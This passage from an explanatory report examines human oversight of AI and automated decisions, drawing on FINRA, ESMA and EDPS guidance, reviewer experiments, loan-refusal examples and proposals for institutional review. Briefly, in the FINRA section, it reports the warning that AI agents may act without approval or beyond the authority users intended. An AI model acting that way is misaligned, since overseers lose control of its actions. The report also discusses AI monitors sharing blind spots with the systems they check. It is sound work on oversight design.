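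The adviser's responsibility matters because a regulator can suspend or cancel the adviser's registration. An Australian customer who gets bad advice can complain about the firm, but no individual has approved her portfolio. However, the Australian guide explicitly requires someone to understand the algorithm, and an adviser who reviews clients one at a time may never notice that the software invests too aggressively for all 62-year-olds. A firm could combine the two approaches by having advisers check each portfolio and someone else look for patterns in their changes.

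Canada has so far kept the human adviser's role in automated advice, even as AI has become more capable. In a December 2024 consultation on AI, its regulators doubted that firms could replace an adviser's decisions with those of AI systems and still consistently meet their obligations to clients.

### What does FINRA expect of people who supervise AI agents?

US brokers mostly use generative AI, which produces text and other content, to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA's (2025) annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, has a section on these tools. The section also discusses AI agents for the first time, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An agent is a system that can plan and carry out a task by itself, such as investigating a complaint by searching a customer's records and drafting a reply.

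The report creates no new requirements. FINRA says its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm that relies on generative AI for supervision still needs a reasonably designed supervisory system under Rule 3110. The report lists practices for firms to consider, including testing a tool for accuracy and reliability, having people review its outputs, and checking regularly for errors and bias.

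FINRA also suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. Suppose a customer writes a four-page complaint and says on the third page that she never authorised one of the trades. An AI tool summarises the letter as a complaint about fees, and a registered principal reads the summary and approves a $40 refund. The principal holds the right registration and has read everything on the screen. Only someone who compares the letter with the summary can find the error, and the firm can do that later if it has kept both. If the error began with a new model version, the firm can also use the version record to identify other summaries to recheck.

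Agents make this harder because they take many steps before anyone sees a result. FINRA warns that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It asks firms to consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what an agent does, and how to restrict what it can do.

A checkpoint needs to come before any step that is hard to reverse. In the complaint example, a person could let the agent search records freely but require approval for each letter or payment. Approving every search would mean hundreds of clicks a day, and the approvals would soon resemble the Citigroup pop-up. If the reviewer approves only the final letter, their judgment depends on which records the agent looked at, so they need to see a list of those records too.

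One risk the report lists is that a general-purpose agent may not know enough about the securities business to handle complex tasks consistently. FINRA suggests that both business and technology experts help decide whether a firm adopts a generative AI tool, but it does not describe what the person at a checkpoint should know about the case. For example, an agent might recommend exchanging one annuity, a contract that pays a regular income, for another. A reviewer who has never studied surrender charges, the fees for leaving such a contract early, may approve a well-written recommendation that costs the customer $9,000.

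ESMA's briefing, published two months after FINRA's report, covers firms that use machine learning or generative AI to produce a signal to buy or sell. A conventional algorithm then acts on the signal, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to take the full range of possible signals into account when they set their limits. A price collar works just as well on these orders, because it rejects an extreme price whatever the reason for it. But if the AI misreads a news story and produces a signal to sell a sound company's shares at the current price in ordinary quantities, the orders will pass every limit, and the trader watching the screen will see nothing unusual.

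## What makes review better, and what can be done when no reviewer can judge the output?

Some experiments support three ways of helping reviewers catch wrong outputs: having them judge the case before they see the output, giving them evidence they can check quickly, and showing them the system's mistakes in training. None of these works everywhere, and the first can make reviewers reject more correct outputs. Longer reviews, written reasons and protection for reviewers who override the system are sensible, but nobody has clearly measured how they affect the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch. If no available reviewer can judge an output, an organisation has to check it in some other way, leave the decision to people, or admit that a machine decides and offer an appeal.

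### Judging the case before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees "refuse" first may read the file looking for reasons to refuse. The bank in the loan example could hide the proposal until the employee has read the payslips and entered his own decision. If he enters "approve" and the screen then shows "refuse", he knows there is a disagreement to resolve.

Psychologists call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested answers. Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation or similar information. Others had to choose first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. When the AI was wrong, the first group picked the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group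 27% of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

When people were forced to think, the catch rate more than tripled, but seeing a wrong suggestion still did harm, and there was no gain across all the questions combined. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that forcing functions also made people rely less on correct suggestions.

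The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer with those who saw it at once. The 19 radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. On the findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, those who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, the four-point gain could be chance. Those who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, so its advice, good or bad, had little influence on them.

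If the system is better than its reviewers, delaying its advice may do more harm than good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without it scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points. These are overall scores, so they don't show which group caught more of the AI's errors.

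Some reviewers also resist being slowed down. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated employee could type "refuse" in the first box of every file just to reach the next screen.

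In a stricter design, the "hybrid confirmation tree" of *Beyond AI advice*, the person and the system each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Applied to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, this method was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

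However, the gain came entirely from accepting more correct outputs. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with AI advice, because the second person sided with the AI's wrong answer about half the time. A bank that wants fewer mistakes overall might choose this design, but a returning parent whose proposed refusal is wrong would probably do worse under it.

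### Time, and evidence that is quick to check

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers sufficient time, and notes that how much they need depends on the judgement. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. The case for longer reviews relies mostly on extreme examples, such as Cigna's doctors, who could not have judged a claim in 1.2 seconds. A bank can't infer from this whether a fifteen-minute review is better than an eight-minute one.

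Giving reviewers more time is also expensive. In a seven-hour day, an employee can review 105 files at four minutes each or 28 at fifteen. A bank that chose fifteen minutes would need nearly four times as many reviewers, and when some of them were ill, it would have to let the queue grow or let the others spend less than fifteen minutes on each file.

Better evidence can achieve some of the same effect with less work. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of trusting it. They tested this in five studies where people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had one, and fewer still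 when the explanation was easier to check.

The bank could apply this by replacing the words "fall in income" with a chart of the twelve monthly deposits. The employee would see at a glance that the last two were back at £2,800. A page of text about how the model weighs income might take as long to read as the payslips, and he still would not know whether this applicant had returned to work.

An explanation can be easy to read without being easy to check. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. They could follow the reasoning, but the explanations gave them no independent fact to compare with the patient.

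Recent results on interface design are discouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of the correct advice with one version of the interface and 77.4% with another, but they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice with the first and 35.4% with the second. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people told correct advice from wrong, was only about 0.3 with the first and 0.4 with the second when calculated from those rates, so the versions differed mainly in how readily people went along with the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found no significant difference between explanations and predicted probabilities in helping people recover from an AI's errors on a reasoning task.

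The wording of an output may matter more than the amount of detail. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to a man in a mental health crisis. A biased AI led them to send the police more often for Black or Muslim men when it recommended sending them, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. Similarly, a screen that shows "average income below £1,800" leaves the employee more to decide than one that shows "refuse".

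### Training on the system's mistakes

The EDPS advises showing reviewers a sample of cases in which the system was wrong, and cites research in which seeing failures firsthand during training reduced automation bias. A lender who has seen the system wrongly refuse five applicants who had taken parental leave has a reason to check the latest payslips of the sixth. General training helps less, as the doctors in Pakistan showed after their 20-hour course on AI.

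*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Training on known mistakes doesn't prepare reviewers for mistakes nobody has found yet, and it goes out of date when the developer changes the model. If the bank shows reviewers only failures, they may come to expect too many and start reversing correct refusals, so the sample should include correct outputs that look suspicious.

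### Reasons, rewards and protection

Reviewers could be asked for a short reason, such as "payslips for May and June still show £800", when they agree with an output as well as when they override it. This would remove the shortcut in the Polish job centres' software, which let counsellors agree without giving a reason. Writing reasons for 2,000 refusals at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours. The effect on the catch rate is unproven, and reviewers can paste the same sentence into every file. The EDPS's suggestions on training mention an explanation only for rejecting an output, which by itself would recreate the Polish imbalance.

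Protecting reviewers from penalties is also recommended, but its effect has not been measured. The EDPS argues that reviewers can exercise their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding, and the Platform Work Directive writes some of that protection into law. However, a rule against punishing overrides could shelter a careless reviewer. An employer can reduce this problem by judging reviewers on their catch rate and false override rate over many files, rather than on whether one borrower defaulted.

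There is better evidence for rewarding accuracy. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the payment for a correct answer, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying for accuracy increased correct answers when people had AI advice, and that the advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when it was wrong. A bank could therefore add a third button, "I can't judge this", and count its use as a proper review. These experiments were short and the payments were small, and a bank can pay a bonus for accuracy only if it knows which decisions were right.

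### Sending reviewers the right cases

A reviewer's time does the most good on files where the system is likely to be wrong and the reviewer is likely to notice. Suppose 200 of the bank's 2,000 proposed refusals concern applicants whose deposits dropped and then recovered, and 40 of those 200 are wrong. Reviewing only these files for fifteen minutes each takes 50 hours, compared with 133 hours for four minutes on every file. One in five of these refusals is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall, so a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors reduces mistakes as long as he wrongly reverses fewer than 10% of the correct refusals. The limit was 2.1% when he reviewed all 2,000 files. However, nobody reviews the other 1,800 files, which contain 60 wrong refusals.

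It is hard to identify the cases that people will judge better than the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried using the AI's confidence to do this. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. The AI was right 68.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so dividing the questions perfectly between them could have raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Dividing them by the AI's confidence raised it by 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

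The parental-leave refusal would get through for the same reason, as a confident red light. The participants had no special training, so experts might have added more. With newer models, though, people can probably add less on questions like these. A bank that knows about a specific flaw, such as the averaging rule, can sort files by that flaw instead. It would still need to review a random sample of the remaining files to find flaws it doesn't know about.

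### How reviewers lose their skill

All these remedies assume that reviewers can still judge a case, but working with the system may erode that ability. In the 2025 study of Polish colonoscopies, the share of unaided examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell by six percentage points after their clinics introduced AI. The study compared about 800 examinations from before the change with about 650 from after it. With samples of that size, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about two to ten points, and AI may not be the only cause.

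Gaube and colleagues attribute such losses of skill to lost practice, lost feedback and the habit of leaving mental work to the machine. During a colonoscopy, for example, the software marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who gets used to these prompts may search less actively, and the loss shows only when the prompts stop or the software misses something.

Unaided practice might counter this. The bank could have each reviewer decide one file in ten from the documents alone, then tell them the right answer. Reviewers need that feedback because they may have picked up the system's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had done a simulated diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it. A reviewer who has confirmed hundreds of refusals based on twelve-month averages may likewise start using such averages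 in their own decisions.

No trial has yet shown that such a schedule maintains reviewers' skills, or how much practice they would need. It could also harm the people whose cases they practise on. If the software helps doctors find growths, doctors who examine every tenth patient without it could miss some. Reviewers can avoid that problem by practising on closed files and recorded examinations, and a bank that already builds test files for its reviewers can use those for practice too.

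### What can be done when nobody can judge the output?

These remedies sometimes fail because the output is too complex to follow, the system is more accurate than any available reviewer, or there are too many outputs to read. A reviewer added in these cases would sign off on the outputs but could do little to check them.

One option is to break the output into parts that people can check. Xu and colleagues had the AI divide the questions it was least confident about into smaller ones, then passed the low-confidence parts to people. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. It did not rise on detecting deception. The researchers think the AI had split up what a conversation was about, which didn't help people tell whether a speaker was lying.

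Checking a loan refusal is fairly easy to divide among several people. One can confirm the applicant's income, another the debts and another the rent, all without understanding the model. But even if all three figures are right, the refusal can still be wrong if the model gives too much weight to a brief fall in income, so someone also has to judge the decision as a whole.

Software can check every output, even when the volume is large. A simple program could compare each applicant's average income with her last two deposits and hold any refusal where they differ by more than a fifth. A second AI model can look for less predictable errors. Xu and colleagues accept that AI overseers are often more effective than people and easier to scale, but warn that they may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. If the bank trained both models on its past loans, few of which went to people returning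 from parental leave, the second model might approve the first one's mistake. The bank therefore has to test the checking software with known errors, as it would test an employee.

Auditing results in aggregate can expose a bad rule, such as the twelve-month average, even if nobody can say which refusals were wrong. The EDPS recommends using samples that represent different groups and sampling risky or uncertain decisions at higher rates. An audit can work even when the system outperforms every reviewer, as long as the bank eventually learns enough outcomes to compare. Like other supervision of the system, it comes too late to help applicants the bank has already refused.

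An organisation can also decline to automate. Green would leave a decision entirely to people when it needs much individual discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. He would rely mainly or solely on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, since too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Declining to automate also harms people if human decision-makers make more mistakes than the system would have, so the bank needs to compare the system with its actual lenders, not with an ideal one.

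The remaining option is to tell people that the decision is automated, explain it and let them appeal. This is more honest than having a reviewer approve each decision in twenty seconds, and staff can give those who appeal a proper review. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people after the harm has happened, and that many lack the means or knowledge to use them. The objection is strongest where applicants can't see the error, and weaker in the parental-leave case, where the woman would know what to correct if she were given a specific explanation.

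For ordinary loans, an openly automated decision with software checks, audits and a well-staffed appeals process seems better than a nominal human review of every refusal. For a decision that is hard to reverse, such as removing a child from home, a later appeal is a poor substitute for someone who can judge the case beforehand. If nobody can judge it, that is a reason not to let the system decide.

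### Should institutions be the safeguard?

Green argues that governments should stop relying on individual reviewers as the main protection. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. In his account, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, and the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms because officials can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard.

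Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

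Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to explain in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. If the plan relies on human reviewers, the agency would also need evidence that they can do the job, from experiments first on members of the public and then on the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Green bases the proposal on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

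Testing of this kind might have exposed the faults in Michigan's MIDAS system before the state used it to accuse thousands of people of fraud. It also puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. But approval can become a rubber stamp too, if a council receives a 300-page report and has nobody who can evaluate it. The proposal is also designed for government, so a regulator would need to take the council's role for a private bank.

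The main objection to relying on institutional approval of a system is that individuals still need someone to hear their case. A council could reasonably approve a system that gets 95% of its refusals right, but 100 of every 2,000 refused applicants would still have a valid complaint. A report assessing the system in January also can't take account of a woman who returns to work in June. Binns's argument for individual justice applies here, and Green accepts that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement need a person.

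The two positions are compatible if the institution has to prove that its hearings work. Johann Laux, whose principles of "institutionalised distrust" the EDPS summarises, would require organisations to justify a system in detail and let people challenge it in court. He would also rotate auditors and review panels so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they oversee. The bank would then have to publish how often its appeal reviewers catch known errors, and the woman could still send her employer's letter to a reviewer.

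### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 paper that Green cites, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people who chose it.

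Green describes the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it.

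Green concedes that the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, so his is not a pure case. The bank employee's is closer to one. If the woman sues over the refusal, the log will include his name, his click and the four minutes he spent on the review, but it may not record that the bank had left the payslips off his screen.

The concept implies that a court or regulator should ask what the reviewer could have found out before asking what he missed. Green would still hold reviewers accountable, but less so if the organisation should not have been using the system or if it expected oversight that nobody could reasonably have provided. By that test, a lawyer who files invented cases without looking them up deserves blame, but the bank employee who can't see the deposits does not.

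In England and the United States, an employer is generally liable to outsiders for harm that its staff negligently cause in their work, so a refused applicant would usually sue the bank rather than the reviewer. The reviewer mainly risks dismissal and, if a licensed professional, disciplinary action. Laws that put a reviewer's name on the decision, as SB 1120 does, increase these risks. Such laws are fair only if the reviewer has the time and evidence to decide and can refuse to sign without losing the job.

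Test results could help settle who was at fault. If the bank's tests show that reviewers catch only one in ten parental-leave errors, the bank can hardly claim that a reviewer who missed one was unusually careless. The results would also show that the bank knew its safeguard was weak. That could discourage banks from testing, unless regulators require the tests or treat a failure to test as evidence against the bank.

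Restricting what reviewers can do can prevent harm, but it may also remove the genuine responsibility that the organisation wanted a person to have. *Don't blame me* (2026) raises this concern about an experiment in which an AI greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or only one to choose from. A reviewer with only one available action has no decision to make, so the organisation that designed the screen should be responsible for the result.
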